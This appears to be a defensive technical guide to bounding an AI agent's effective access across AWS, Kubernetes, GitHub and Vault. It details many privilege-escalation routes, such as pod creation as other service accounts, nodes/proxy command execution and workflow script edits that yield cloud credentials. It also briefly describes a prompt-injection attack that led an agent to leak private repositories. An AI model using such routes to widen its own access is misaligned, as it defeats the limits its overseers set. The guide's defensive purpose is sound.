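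When a role in one account requests access to a resource in another, AWS evaluates the request in both accounts, and both must allow it. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of a role, Demo, whose identity policy allows every object operation on a production bucket in another account. The bucket policy lets Demo read and write objects but not delete them, so Demo can't delete any. If the role and bucket were in the same account, the identity policy alone would allow deletion. Naming the session doesn't bypass the permissions boundary here either because, according to Tenable, every check in both accounts must allow a cross-account request.

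An agent can also reach another account by assuming a role there. AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM* notes that a caller who uses a resource policy keeps its existing permissions, while assuming a role replaces them with the role's. The replacement doesn't reduce an agent's effective access, because the agent can keep both sets of credentials and switch between them.

A role's trust policy has to accept callers from inside AWS too, but the sources differ on whether a caller in the same account also needs an identity policy that allows it to assume the role. SpecterOps says both policies must allow it. Tenable says the trust policy is enough if it names the calling role directly, but if it names the whole account, the caller also needs an identity policy. AWS's general rule for resource policies in the same account supports Tenable's version.

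An upper bound should therefore include any role whose trust policy names a role the agent has, if the other limits allow it. The permissions boundary on `ops-agent-role` prevents this, because it allows only get actions on `app-logs`. A trust policy that named the role's session, rather than the role itself, could still let the agent assume another role despite that boundary.

Encryption keys in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) follow a stricter rule. Each key has exactly one key policy, and an allow in an identity policy has no effect on the key unless the key policy permits identity policies to grant access. An administrator role can therefore be unable to use a key in its own account. A deny in an identity policy takes effect even without that permission.

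The default key policy names the account. AWS explains that this lets identity policies allow access to the key, but does not by itself give any role access. A grant, which is a separate authorisation attached to the key, can also permit certain operations.

A reviewer who looks for permissions on encryption keys only in a role's identity policies can miss access as well as overstate it. In an example from Tenable, the policy of a key that AWS manages for Lambda lets principals in the account encrypt and decrypt through Lambda even if their identity policies don't mention keys. The reviewer has to start from the key policy, then check whether it lets identity policies grant access and whether the key has any grants.

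### `deploy-role` and permissions that lead to other identities

The company also has a role called `deploy-role`, which `ops-agent` does not yet hold. The identity policy for `deploy-role` allows it to update the code of the Lambda function `billing-job` and to pass any role to an AWS service. Its boundary allows the code update but neither allows nor denies passing roles. No resource policy grants further permissions, and no other policy limits either operation.

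```
Identity = {update code of billing-job, pass any role}
Boundary = {update code of billing-job}
Allowed  = {update code of billing-job}
```

One pair remains. SpecterOps uses a similar role to show why reading only the identity policy is misleading. That role's identity policy let it create functions and pass any role to them, which by itself would let it run its own code with an administrator's permissions. Its permissions boundary allowed function changes and logging but not passing roles, so the role couldn't do this. If someone later adds that permission to the boundary, the role will be able to, even though its identity policy hasn't changed.

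Passing a role matters because it can give the caller access to another identity. Several other permissions have the same effect:

| Permission | What it can lead to | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a role to a service | The permissions of the passed role | Permission to create or change something that runs under it, and a trust policy that accepts the service |
| Change a function's code | The permissions of the role the function runs under | The function has to run |
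| Edit an identity policy | More permissions for a user or role | The agent has to hold that identity or be able to obtain it |
| Edit a trust policy | The role to which the trust policy belongs | The other policies must allow the agent to assume the role |
| Send commands to a virtual machine | The machine's role | The machine has to accept commands from AWS's management service |

The one pair `deploy-role` still has is in this table. The function already has a role, so changing its code doesn't require permission to pass one. Cutting `deploy-role` from two pairs to one therefore removes one route to another identity but leaves a different one open.

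If `ops-agent-role` could add permissions to its own identity policy, its boundary would still limit it to the get action on `app-logs`, unless it could also change or remove the boundary. AWS therefore denies the delegate permission to edit the boundary policies or remove them from users in its guidance on delegating user management.

That guidance also shows how someone can extend their access by creating a new identity. An employee called Zhang may create users. His boundary does not allow him to access storage buckets, but he can create a user who can read them. AWS notes that his manager is in effect trusting him with the storage service.

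Some permissions matter mainly in combination. SpecterOps gives the example of permissions to create a role, attach a policy to a role and assume a role. Each may allow little alone, depending on which roles already exist, but an identity with all three can give itself an administrator role. AWSHound therefore records the combination as one link to control of the account.

### Checking the answer

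AWS's policy simulator shows whether the policies it evaluates would allow an identity to perform given actions on given resources, without sending the real requests. The reviewer can test several actions at once, and the simulator checks each action against each resource. AWS added the simulator to the main IAM console on 30 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026).

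AWS's *How to simulate policies* describes a test that suits the example. The reviewer simulates deletion from `app-logs`, and the simulator shows that the boundary blocks it. The reviewer then excludes the boundary and runs the simulation again. If the simulator now allows deletion, only the boundary was preventing it. The same test works for passing a role with `deploy-role`.

A denial in the simulator doesn't prove that AWS would deny the real request. If the reviewer omits a value that a condition needs, the simulator returns an implicit deny, although a real request might include the value and succeed. The console also can't simulate resource policies for roles, so it would miss a bucket policy that restored `ops-agent-role`'s permission to delete. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* adds that the simulator doesn't support RCPs and that results can differ from live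 behaviour when one role assumes another. It recommends also checking policies against the live environment.

IAM Access Analyzer starts from a resource and reports who can access it. Its external analysis looks for access from outside a zone of trust, which is a chosen account or organisation. AWS treats all access from inside that zone as trusted, so an external analysis of the whole organisation would produce no finding about `ops-agent-role`.

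The internal analysis, which AWS added in June 2025, is more useful for checking an agent's access. The reviewer selects important resources, and the analyser lists the users and roles in the account or organisation that can access them. AWS evaluates identity policies, resource policies, SCPs and RCPs together. At launch, the analysis covered storage buckets, DynamoDB tables and snapshots of RDS databases, and AWS reviewed the policies daily. If the reviewer selected `app-logs`, the findings should include `ops-agent-role`. Lambda functions weren't supported at launch, so the analysis would not have shown that `deploy-role` could change `billing-job`.

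Access Analyzer relies on automated reasoning, which AWS describes as applying mathematical logic to questions about permissions. The simulator tests the values the reviewer enters, whereas a solver can treat the details of the request as unknowns and look for any values the policies would allow. If none exist, it has proved that the policies allow no such request, even one nobody thought to test. The proof covers only the policies and resources in the analysis. A finding that a role can read a bucket also doesn't establish whether an agent could obtain that role.

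The same method can check a policy before anyone deploys it. Access Analyzer can report whether an edited policy grants access that the old version didn't, or whether it allows actions that the company considers critical. AWS (2024) added checks for public access and access to critical resources. These checks help stop access from growing, but they don't list everything a role can do.

For chains of identities, a reviewer needs an offline evaluator, which downloads the policies, applies AWS's rules and connects the results in a graph. SpecterOps's tool AWSHound does this for a whole organisation. In one run, SpecterOps used it to process more than 500 accounts in about 15 minutes, producing about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million links. Some other tools record relationships without fully evaluating the policies. SpecterOps says that one of them, IAMhounddog, doesn't apply boundaries, so it would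 probably report that `deploy-role` can pass any role. SpecterOps has an interest in this comparison, but a reviewer can test the difference with a single role.

AWSHound can also miss access. It leaves out storage buckets unless the user turns on their collection. If it can't read a key policy, it treats the policy as allowing nothing, and it doesn't yet handle access to keys from other accounts. Its path search follows only 36 of its 156 kinds of link and stops when a role reads a stored secret. If the secret is a credential, the reviewer has to continue the path by hand. AWSHound never connects to the Kubernetes API. It can infer from AWS settings that a cluster's workloads may assume a role, but not which workloads are running or what Kubernetes allows them to do.

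## Working out what Kubernetes allows a service account

In Kubernetes' usual permission system, role-based access control (RBAC), if one rule allows an operation, no other RBAC rule can take it away. By contrast, an AWS permissions boundary can block access that a role's policies allow. The lack of such limits in RBAC makes a service account's direct access fairly easy to calculate. Its effective access is harder to calculate because several Kubernetes permissions allow much more than their names suggest.

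### Roles and bindings

RBAC splits each grant into a role, which lists permissions, and a binding, which gives those permissions to people, groups or service accounts. Each permission combines a verb, such as get, list or create, with a kind of resource, such as pods or secrets. A secret is a Kubernetes object that stores passwords, tokens or keys.

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes two kinds of role and two kinds of binding, which administrators can combine in three ways:

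| Role | Binding | Where the permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Role | RoleBinding | The namespace that contains both |
| ClusterRole | RoleBinding | Only the binding's namespace |
| ClusterRole | ClusterRoleBinding | The whole cluster |

The scope of a ClusterRole's permissions depends on the binding, so a reviewer can't determine it from the role alone. If a ClusterRole allows reading secrets, a RoleBinding in the namespace `development` gives access only to the secrets in that namespace, while a ClusterRoleBinding gives access to every secret in the cluster.

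A rule can name the individual objects it covers, but this doesn't work for creating a deployment or a pod, because the new object's name may not be available when the API server checks the permission. RBAC therefore can't limit `ops-agent` to creating one particular deployment.

A role can also gain permissions without anyone editing it. A wildcard in a role covers resource types added to the cluster later. Kubernetes builds some ClusterRoles, including the built-in `view`, `edit` and `admin` roles, by combining every ClusterRole that has a certain label, so a new ClusterRole with that label adds its permissions to them. As with AWS trust policies, the reviewer should read the current roles from the running cluster.

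### Adding up the bindings

Because RBAC has no deny rules, an account's permissions are the union of everything its bindings grant:

```
Allowed = Pairs(B1) ∪ Pairs(B2) ∪ ... ∪ Pairs(Bn)
```

Here B1 to Bn are all the bindings that name the account or one of its groups, and Pairs(B) is the set of operation-resource pairs that binding B grants where it applies. Deleting one of these bindings removes a pair from the account's access only if none of the others grants it.

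A search for the service account's name misses bindings that grant it permissions through its groups. A service account in `payments` also belongs to `system:serviceaccounts:payments`, which covers all service accounts in that namespace, `system:serviceaccounts`, which covers all service accounts in the cluster, and `system:authenticated`, which covers all authenticated users. By default these groups grant little more than read access to basic information about the API, but an administrator can bind any role to them. If someone has made every service account a cluster administrator, which Kubernetes strongly discourages, an agent using one has full control of the cluster even if no binding names its account.

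RBAC may not be the only authoriser in a cluster. Kubernetes' *Authorization* explains that the API server can check a request against several authorisers in order, and the first to allow or deny it determines the outcome. If none does either, the API server refuses the request. RBAC never denies requests, but an external authoriser can, and it can also allow operations that no RBAC binding grants. The union of a service account's permissions is therefore complete only if it covers every authoriser the API server uses.

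Members of the group `system:masters` bypass the permission check. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that deleting bindings doesn't remove their access. Membership comes with the login, so the bindings don't show who belongs to the group. This matters most for an agent that uses an administrator's login.

### Admission control

The permission check uses the requester's identity, the verb, the kind of resource, the namespace and sometimes the object's name, but not the object's contents. Admission controllers check the contents afterwards and can change or reject the request. One of them, Pod Security, can reject a pod configured for privileged access to its node.

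Admission control can reduce access but never grant it, because it runs only after an authoriser has allowed the request. It also doesn't apply to reads (get, list and watch requests), so an admission rule can't stop an account that is authorised to get secrets from reading them.

When counting access, the reviewer should keep a pair if admission control would accept at least one version of the request. For example, a rule that blocks privileged pods still lets the agent create ordinary ones.

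The reviewer also has to check whether the agent can change the admission rules. In version 1.37, released in August 2026, a feature that loads these rules from files on disk moved to beta (Kubernetes, 2026). Rules loaded this way can stop an account from editing or deleting the rules stored in the API, even if its permissions would otherwise allow it.

### Permissions that imply others

Since the permission check ignores an object's contents, an account that may create pods in a namespace may create one that runs as any service account there. Kubernetes' good-practice guide lists this and other permissions that can lead to further access:

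| Permission | What it can lead to |
|---|---|
| Create pods, or deployments and other objects that create pods | The namespace's secrets, configuration and storage, and the permissions of all its service accounts |
| List or watch secrets | The contents of the secrets |
| Create `serviceaccounts/token` | A token for an existing service account |
| `impersonate` | The permissions of another user, group or service account |
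| `escalate` on roles | Roles with permissions that the account itself lacks |
| `bind` on roles | Bindings to roles with permissions that the account itself lacks |
| Patch namespaces | Weaker pod security or network rules, through changed labels |
| Create persistent volumes | Files on the node, including other containers' data |
| Change admission webhooks | The contents of objects that anyone creates or changes, and sometimes the power to alter them |
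| Request and approve client certificates | A login under another identity's name |

The built-in roles show how much access permission to create workloads can give. The `view` role doesn't allow reading secrets, because they may contain service account credentials. The `edit` role doesn't allow changing roles or bindings, but it lets its holder run pods as any service account in the namespace and so gain that account's permissions. The Kubernetes documentation advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak. To find what permission to create workloads adds, the reviewer has to list every service account in the namespace and work out what each can access.

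A service account with the `list` permission on secrets can read their contents as well as their names. An account with only `get` has to know a secret's name before it can read it, so `list` is more useful to an agent searching for credentials.

An identity that can request a token for a service account can act as that account without starting a pod. AWS or Vault may also accept the token in exchange for credentials, as the inventory showed.

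Impersonation lets one account make requests as another. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* notes that an administrator can limit this to the service accounts of one namespace, but those accounts may have permissions outside that namespace. If an account can impersonate any user and any group, it can claim membership of `system:masters` and do anything in the cluster.

Kubernetes 1.36 turned on a narrower form of impersonation by default. It requires one permission to impersonate an identity and another for each operation done under that identity. According to the design document, *KEP-5284* (2025), the feature is in beta and should become stable in version 1.38. If the narrower check fails, Kubernetes falls back to the old `impersonate` permission, so existing grants are as broad as before.

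The `escalate` and `bind` permissions let an account bypass a safeguard. Normally, an account can create, edit or bind a role only if it already has every permission in that role. An account that can edit roles and also has `escalate` can add any permission to a role it already holds. An account that can create bindings and also has `bind` can give itself an existing role that is more powerful than its own.

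Permission to change a namespace's labels is most dangerous when combined with permission to create pods. The labels set the namespace's Pod Security rules, and network policies may allow traffic based on labels. An agent with both permissions could relax the rules and then create a pod that the original rules would have blocked.

### The case of `nodes/proxy`

Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which manages the node's containers and has its own API. Monitoring tools use this API to collect logs and measurements. For years, a single permission, `nodes/proxy`, covered most of the API. Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024) explains that an account needed the same permission to read a node's health status as to run commands in its containers. Administrators commonly gave monitoring tools only the `get` verb and treated that access as read-only, because running a command normally requires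 `create`.

In January 2026, a security researcher showed that `get` permission was enough to run commands in any pod on a node whose kubelet the account could reach. The kubelet chooses which verb to check based on the type of web request that opens a connection. A WebSocket, which is a two-way connection, always opens with a GET request, so the kubelet checks for `get` and doesn't check for `create` when the connection is then used to run a command. The Kubernetes project confirms that direct requests to the kubelet also bypass admission control and the Kubernetes audit log.

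The researcher reported the behaviour in November 2025. The maintainers replied in January that it was intended and would not be listed as a vulnerability. They agreed that `nodes/proxy` was risky, but argued that checking both verbs would require coordinated changes to the kubelet and the API server and would be brittle. They preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so that the tools would no longer need `nodes/proxy`. The researcher objected that version 1.35 had already fixed the same mismatch for commands sent through the API server.

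Two days after the researcher published the finding, the maintainers changed the documentation to warn that get on `nodes/proxy` "is not a read-only permission".

The narrower permissions became generally available in version 1.36, which Kubernetes (2026) released in April. They cover listing a node's pods and reading its health status and configuration. Measurements and logs already had their own permissions. A monitoring tool with only these permissions can't run commands through the kubelet.

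The new permissions don't make an existing `nodes/proxy` grant safer. If an account lacks the specific permission for a request, the kubelet checks for `nodes/proxy` instead, so that existing tools continue to work. Running commands still requires `nodes/proxy`. The Kubernetes project may eventually deprecate `nodes/proxy` for monitoring, but the researcher's objection applies until an administrator replaces the grant.

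The researcher found 69 Helm charts (packages for installing software on Kubernetes) that mention `nodes/proxy`. Some grant this permission only if the administrator turns on an optional feature. The figure counts packages rather than clusters, so it doesn't show how many companies are exposed. Still, reviewers have a reason to check the service accounts of monitoring tools, especially if an agent shares one.

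An upper bound should count `get` on `nodes/proxy` as permission to run commands in every container on the nodes it covers. Those containers may hold service account tokens, so the bound should include those accounts' access too. The demonstration of running commands this way required a network connection to the kubelet, and Kubernetes recommends restricting both that connection and the permission.

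### The calculation for `ops-agent`

A single RoleBinding gives `ops-agent`'s service account its permissions in `payments`. The account's groups have only the default permissions, which the example leaves out because every account has them. No other authoriser changes the result.

```
Allowed = {get pods, list pods, create deployments}
```

These three pairs are the service account's direct access. The third also lets `ops-agent` act through another service account, `payments-api`, which is in the `payments` namespace and may get secrets there. `ops-agent` can create a deployment whose pods run as `payments-api` and choose the program they run, so it can use that account's permission to read the secrets.

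```
Through payments-api = {get secrets}
Kubernetes total     = {get pods, list pods, create deployments, get secrets}
```

Following this link raises the Kubernetes count from three pairs to four. `payments-api` can't list secrets, so `ops-agent` needs their names. It can probably find them, since it is allowed to read pod descriptions, which name any secrets the pods load.

Removing the permission from `payments-api` would not be enough to protect the secrets, because `ops-agent` could still create a pod that loads a secret without using `payments-api`. Both routes lead to the same secrets, so they count as one pair in the example.

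In the example, Pod Security blocks privileged pods in `payments`, and `ops-agent` can't change the namespace's labels, so it can't use a privileged pod to take over a node. No admission rule limits which service account a pod may use or which secrets it may load, so `ops-agent` can still reach the secrets by both routes.

### Checking the answer with `kubectl`

The command `kubectl auth can-i` asks the API server whether an account may perform one operation. The answer takes the account's groups and all the cluster's authorisers into account, so it is more reliable than reading the bindings by hand. An administrator can use impersonation to ask about another account. For the two service accounts in the example, the answers are:

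| Service account | Create deployments in `payments`? | Get secrets in `payments`? |
|---|---|---|
| `ops-agent` | Yes | No |
| `payments-api` | No | Yes |

The "No" for `ops-agent` is correct but could mislead a reviewer. The account can't request a secret itself, but it can create a deployment whose pods run as `payments-api`, and those pods can request one. The command checks only the account's own permissions, so the reviewer has to notice this route and check `payments-api` separately.

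Kubernetes can also list the operations an account may perform, but only for one namespace at a time. Neither query runs admission control, so Kubernetes may still refuse a request that either query reported as allowed. For an account with `get` on `nodes/proxy`, the list would show the verb `get` but not that this permission lets the account run commands. The list also would not show what the secrets in `payments` contain or which other systems accept the credentials stored there.

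## Working out what GitHub and Vault allow a token

`ops-agent` uses one token for GitHub and another for Vault. A GitHub token can allow more than its listed permissions, because a program that can change the files in a repository may be able to make GitHub run them. In Vault, attaching another policy to a token can reduce what the token allows.

### Four kinds of GitHub token

A personal access token lets a program act as a GitHub user. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that such a token can do what its owner can do, within the limits chosen for the token. It never adds to the owner's access. A token with the `admin:org` scope, for example, gives no administrative access to an organisation unless the person it belongs to is one of the organisation's owners. The calculation is an intersection of three sets:

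```
Allowed = Owner's access ∩ Token's permissions ∩ Token's repositories
```

GitHub's classic personal tokens use broad groups of permissions called scopes and cover every repository the owner can access. Fine-grained personal tokens use narrower permissions, and the owner can restrict these tokens to chosen repositories. An App installation token depends on the App's permissions rather than a person's. GitHub also issues a token to each workflow job.

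| Token | Upper limit on its access | Repositories | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | The owner's access | All that the owner can access | Optional |
| Fine-grained personal token | The owner's access | All or some of those belonging to one user or organisation | Optional, unless the organisation sets a maximum |
| App installation token | The App's permissions | All or some of those the App can access | One hour |
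| Workflow job token | The job's permissions | The one containing the workflow | When the job ends, or after 24 hours at most |

According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope of a classic token covers reading and writing code, managing collaborators and webhooks, and some organisation-wide resources such as team memberships. No scope gives read-only access to source code, as GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes, so an agent that only needs to read private code also gets permission to change it.

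That is why the coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe had about 40 tools for a read-only task, including 16 that could write. The number of operation-resource pairs grows with each repository the user can access.

In an attack that Invariant Labs reported in 2025, an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Parkinson and colleagues argue that a fine-grained token with read access to one repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Fine-grained tokens also can't cover several organisations at once, or repositories where the user is an outside collaborator, so some users still need classic tokens.

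The reviewer should check how the company's software requests an App installation token. If the request doesn't specify permissions, GitHub gives the token all of the App's permissions. The App may also have more permissions than it now needs. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) added separate permissions for creating repositories and managing installations, partly so that Apps could request fewer sensitive permissions.

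The same month, GitHub (2026) finished changing the format of installation tokens, which are now about 520 characters long instead of 40. Their permissions and one-hour expiry haven't changed, but a search for stored tokens based on the old length will miss the new ones. Both formats start with `ghs_`.

A workflow job token's permissions depend on the repository's settings and the workflow file. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) explains that these tokens could originally read and write almost everything in the repository. GitHub made them read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. A year earlier, Koishybayev and colleagues had found that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows had more permissions than they needed, a result Parkinson and colleagues cite. Older repositories may still have the broad default, so the reviewer has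 to check each one.

### When writing code also means running it

By default, anyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows. GitHub normally uses the workflow file in the commit that starts the run, so someone who can edit that file can decide what the job does. GitHub notes that the job's token may have different permissions from the one used to edit the file.

GitHub separates permission to edit workflow files from permission to write other code. Withholding the workflow permission helps, but a token without it can still add a workflow file if an identical file exists at the same path on another branch. More importantly, most workflows use scripts, tests or configuration stored elsewhere in the repository. An agent that can edit a deployment script may not need to change the workflow file, because the existing workflow will run the new version.

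Code running in a job can use whatever credentials the job receives, which may include stored secrets such as passwords for a deployment service. GitHub hides secrets in the job's logs, but as Houwing points out, the code can still read them. If the job has permission, the code can also request an identity token, which AWS may exchange for a role's credentials. *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (SpecterOps, 2026) describes an intrusion in which attackers used this route.

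An upper bound on an agent's access should therefore include the secrets and identity tokens of every workflow whose code the agent can change and cause to run. The reviewer has to read the workflow files and the scripts they call to identify these workflows.

GitHub (2026) announced two changes in March that would limit what a user with write access can do. At the time, write access included managing the repository's secrets, and GitHub planned to make that a separate permission. It also planned to let administrators tie a secret to particular branches, environments or workflows, so that a modified workflow would not receive it. A reviewer should check whether the organisation has these controls and uses them.

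An agent without write access to a repository can sometimes run code by opening a pull request, which proposes changes to the repository. If the request comes from a fork (a separate copy of the repository), GitHub normally gives the resulting job a read-only token and no secrets. However, a workflow that uses the `pull_request_target` trigger gets access to secrets and a token that can write. Houwing describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, in which a pull request with a malicious branch name was enough to run code in the project's build. Four releases containing a cryptocurrency miner followed.

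A job with a read-only token can still do harm. In 2024, Adnan Khan showed that such a job, even with no secrets, could tamper with the cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, and so attack the workflow that publishes releases. GitHub has since added a setting to limit each job's access to the cache.

Administrators can now separate permission to write code from permission to run it. GitHub (2026) introduced workflow execution protections in June, and they are now generally available. These rules specify which users, Apps and events can start workflows. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* also describes an evaluate mode, which reports what a rule would block without blocking it, so only an active rule reduces the agent's access.

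GitHub also holds some suspicious workflow runs until a collaborator with write access approves them (GitHub, 2026). The hold currently applies only to public repositories and depends on GitHub recognising the run as suspicious, so an upper bound shouldn't rely on it.

### Branch protection, bypass rights and environments

A branch is a separate line of changes in a repository. Companies often deploy from the branch called `main` and protect it with a rule that requires someone to approve each change. If the agent can't bypass the rule, it can't change `main` by itself, but it may still be able to write to other branches and start workflows there.

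SpecterOps warns that branch protection can look correct while allowing more control than the organisation intended. For example, some users or Apps may be allowed to bypass or edit a rule. The rule does not limit the access of an agent that can do either.

Workflows can provide another way around a required approval. GitHub has a setting that stops workflows from approving pull requests, but it initially allowed these approvals so that existing workflows would keep working. Where they are still allowed, an agent that controls a suitable workflow might use it to approve its own change.

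A GitHub deployment environment can have its own secrets, accept jobs only from certain branches, and make jobs wait for approval. How much it limits access to an AWS role also depends on the role's trust policy. Suppose the `production` environment accepts jobs only from a protected `main` branch. If the trust policy accepts only jobs that use `production`, an agent that can't change `main` can't assume the role by writing its own workflow. But the agent may be able to assume it from a job that doesn't use the environment if the policy accepts any workflow in the repository.

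An operation that needs human approval is harder to count because it remains possible if someone agrees to it. A cautious reviewer keeps it in the upper bound and records that it needs approval. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. People may take more care when approving a production deployment, but the figure is a reason not to treat an approval requirement as a refusal.

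GitHound, a free tool from SpecterOps, collects an organisation's roles, branch protection rules, environments, workflow files and token grants, and maps how they connect. It doesn't collect the values of secrets or any source code besides the workflow files, so the reviewer still has to read the scripts that a workflow runs.

### How Vault chooses a rule

A Vault policy lists paths and the capabilities it grants on each one. The main capabilities are create, read, update, patch, delete and list. Vault denies any operation that the token's policies don't allow. Vault's own settings are also under paths that begin with `sys/`, so a token that can update policies there may be able to give itself more access.

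Paths in a Vault policy can contain two kinds of wildcard. A plus sign matches a single segment, so `secret/+/payments` covers `secret/dev/payments` and `secret/prod/payments`. An asterisk matches anything that follows, but it works only at the end of a path. HashiCorp's *Introduction to policies* warns that people often put one in the middle.

For each requested path, a reviewer can work out the answer in four steps:

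1. Collect the patterns that match the path from all the token's policies.
2. Keep only the most specific pattern.
3. If several policies contain that exact pattern, combine the capabilities they give.
4. If one of those capabilities is `deny`, refuse the request. Otherwise, allow only the capabilities in the combined set.

An exact path takes priority over a wildcard pattern. Between two patterns, HashiCorp gives priority to the one whose first wildcard comes later, and uses further rules to break ties. The policy for `ops-agent` has read on `secret/*` and deny on `secret/prod/*`, with these results:

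| Requested path | Matching patterns | Pattern that counts | Can `ops-agent` read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `secret/dev/api-key` | `secret/*` | `secret/*` | Yes |
| `secret/prod/api-key` | `secret/*` and `secret/prod/*` | `secret/prod/*` | No |

A deny in Vault is weaker than an explicit deny in AWS. If another policy allowed reading the exact path `secret/prod/api-key`, `ops-agent` could read that secret, because the exact path is more specific than `secret/prod/*`. Deny takes precedence only among rules with the same pattern, although HashiCorp's documentation says it always does.

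Access can also shrink without any deny. Suppose a token has policy A, and an administrator attaches policy B so that its holder can see the names of production secrets:

```
Policy A:  read on secret/*
Policy B:  list on secret/prod/*

With A:        read everything under secret/
With A and B:  read everything under secret/ except secret/prod/
               list the names under secret/prod/
```

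Policy B has the more specific pattern for production secrets, so Vault ignores policy A for those secrets. The token can now list their names but can no longer read their contents. Combining the access from A and B, as one would with Kubernetes bindings, would wrongly include read access.

Access from separate tokens does add up, because an agent can use each token in turn. The reviewer should apply the matching rule to each token and then combine the results. This matters if the agent can create new tokens. A new token can normally have only policies listed on the token that created it, but it can leave some out. In the example above, an agent with A and B could create a token with only A and regain permission to read production secrets, unless a policy attached to its identity still prevented it.

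The version of Vault's key-value store can also change what a token can read. In version 1, which the example uses, a production secret has a path such as `secret/prod/api-key`. In version 2, Vault checks the policy against `secret/data/prod/api-key` instead. A deny on `secret/prod/*` doesn't match that path, but read on `secret/*` does, so the same policy would expose the production secrets.

### Reading a path can create a login

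Vault's capabilities usually correspond to the type of web request, not to what the request does. A program asks for new database credentials with a GET request, which normally only reads data, so Vault requires only the read capability. A Vault policy with only read capabilities can therefore let an agent create logins in other systems.

When an administrator reduces an agent's access, the effect on existing tokens depends on what the administrator changes. Vault fixes a token's list of policy names when it issues the token, but reads the contents of those policies each time the token is used. Vault can also apply identity policies, which depend on the identity behind the token and the groups that identity belongs to.

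| Change | Effect on a token already issued |
|---|---|
| Edit a policy named on the token | Applies the next time someone uses the token |
| Change which policies Vault attaches at login | None, because only new tokens get the new list |
| Change the identity's groups | Can change its identity policies |

Logging in to Vault again doesn't cancel the old token, so if an administrator removes a policy from the agent's Vault role, the reviewer has to check for older tokens that still have it. Editing the policy itself stops the agent from using such a token to create more database logins, but doesn't disable the ones it already has, because the database doesn't check Vault's policies when someone uses a login.

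### The calculation for `ops-agent`

The GitHub token covers only `infra`. Vault's default policy gives tokens some basic permissions, such as looking up their own details, which the example leaves out. The direct access is:

```
GitHub = {read infra, write infra}
Vault  = {read secret/* except secret/prod/*,
          read database/creds/payments-ro}
```

An existing workflow in `infra` runs a script from the repository whenever someone changes `main`, and its job can request an identity token. The App can't edit workflow files, but it can edit the script. No branch protection rule covers `main`, the workflow doesn't use an environment, and no execution rule prevents the App from starting it. `ops-agent` can therefore use its write access to `infra` to run its own code in that job and request an identity token.

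This would not work the same way with the token GitHub issues to a workflow job, because GitHub doesn't start another workflow when a job uses that token to push a change. This restriction prevents endless loops. It doesn't apply to `ops-agent`, because its token comes from the company's own App.

In Vault, `ops-agent` can't edit policies or create tokens, so it can't remove the deny on production secrets. It can read the other secrets if it knows their names. It can't list the names, but the configuration files in `infra` may contain them, so an upper bound should include all of these other secrets.

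Reading `database/creds/payments-ro` gives `ops-agent` a login that can read the payments database, so the agent's effective access includes reading that database. The reviewer has checked the instruction Vault uses to create the login, and it grants no permission to change the data.

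## Combining four systems into one set of reachable actions

Three of the four identities that `ops-agent` starts with give it access to others. Its Kubernetes account can start pods that run as `payments-api`, its GitHub token can change code that a workflow runs, and its Vault token can obtain a database login. The new identities have their own permissions, which may give access to still more identities. To find the agent's effective access, a reviewer follows these links until they lead to nothing new.

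### The loop

The procedure is short:

```
I = the identities the agent starts with
P = the pairs allowed to each identity in I

repeat
    N = identities not yet in I that the agent can obtain using I and P
    for each identity n in N
        add n to I
        add the pairs allowed to n to P
until N is empty
```

When the loop ends, I holds every identity the agent can obtain, and P is its effective access.

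The reviewer has to work out each identity's pairs using the rules and limits of its own system before combining them. For example, the permissions boundary on `ops-agent-role` allows only get on `app-logs`. Applying that boundary after pooling all the agent's grants would remove the agent's Kubernetes, GitHub and Vault access, which the boundary doesn't affect.

Most of the work is in finding N. A link to a new identity usually has several conditions, as the one from `infra` to `deploy-role` shows:

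```
IF    the agent can change code in infra
AND   a workflow in infra runs that code
AND   the workflow's job can request an identity token
AND   the trust policy of deploy-role accepts the token
THEN  the agent can obtain deploy-role
```

Only the first condition is one of the agent's permissions. The other three depend on how the company has set up GitHub and AWS, so a list of the agent's permissions isn't enough to find this link.

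The loop never removes an identity or a pair, so the reviewer can follow the links in any order and get the same result. It helps to record which permission led to each identity, because a list of access alone doesn't explain how the agent gets it.

### Steps that need several permissions at once

Many tools store identities and resources as a graph, in which an edge from one item to another means that whoever controls the first can get to the second. A path search treats each edge as sufficient by itself. This works for changing the code of an existing function, but creating a new function that runs under a powerful role requires permission both to create the function and to pass the role. If the graph has a separate edge for each permission, the search will either report a route that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

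AWSHound avoids this by checking for the whole combination before it draws an edge. For example, it checks for all three permissions that together give control of an AWS account. SpecterOps keeps the separate permissions as properties of the edge, so a reviewer can see which policy supplied each one. More edges lead from the account to everything inside it, so the search can continue.

A route can also exist when no single identity has every permission it requires, as Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) point out in *SkyEye*. An agent can pool permissions from different identities for a step only if the step takes more than one request. Creating a role, attaching a policy and assuming the role are separate requests, so an agent with two identities could make some requests as one and the rest as the other. Passing a role to a new function is part of the request that creates the function, so one identity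 needs both permissions. P therefore has to record which identity holds each pair.

Sometimes an identity needs a piece of information to gain further access. SpecterOps built a demonstration organisation in which one role can assume another only if it supplies an agreed value, called an external ID. The first role can also read the stored copy of that value, so it can meet the condition. A reviewer who saw only the condition might think it blocked the route.

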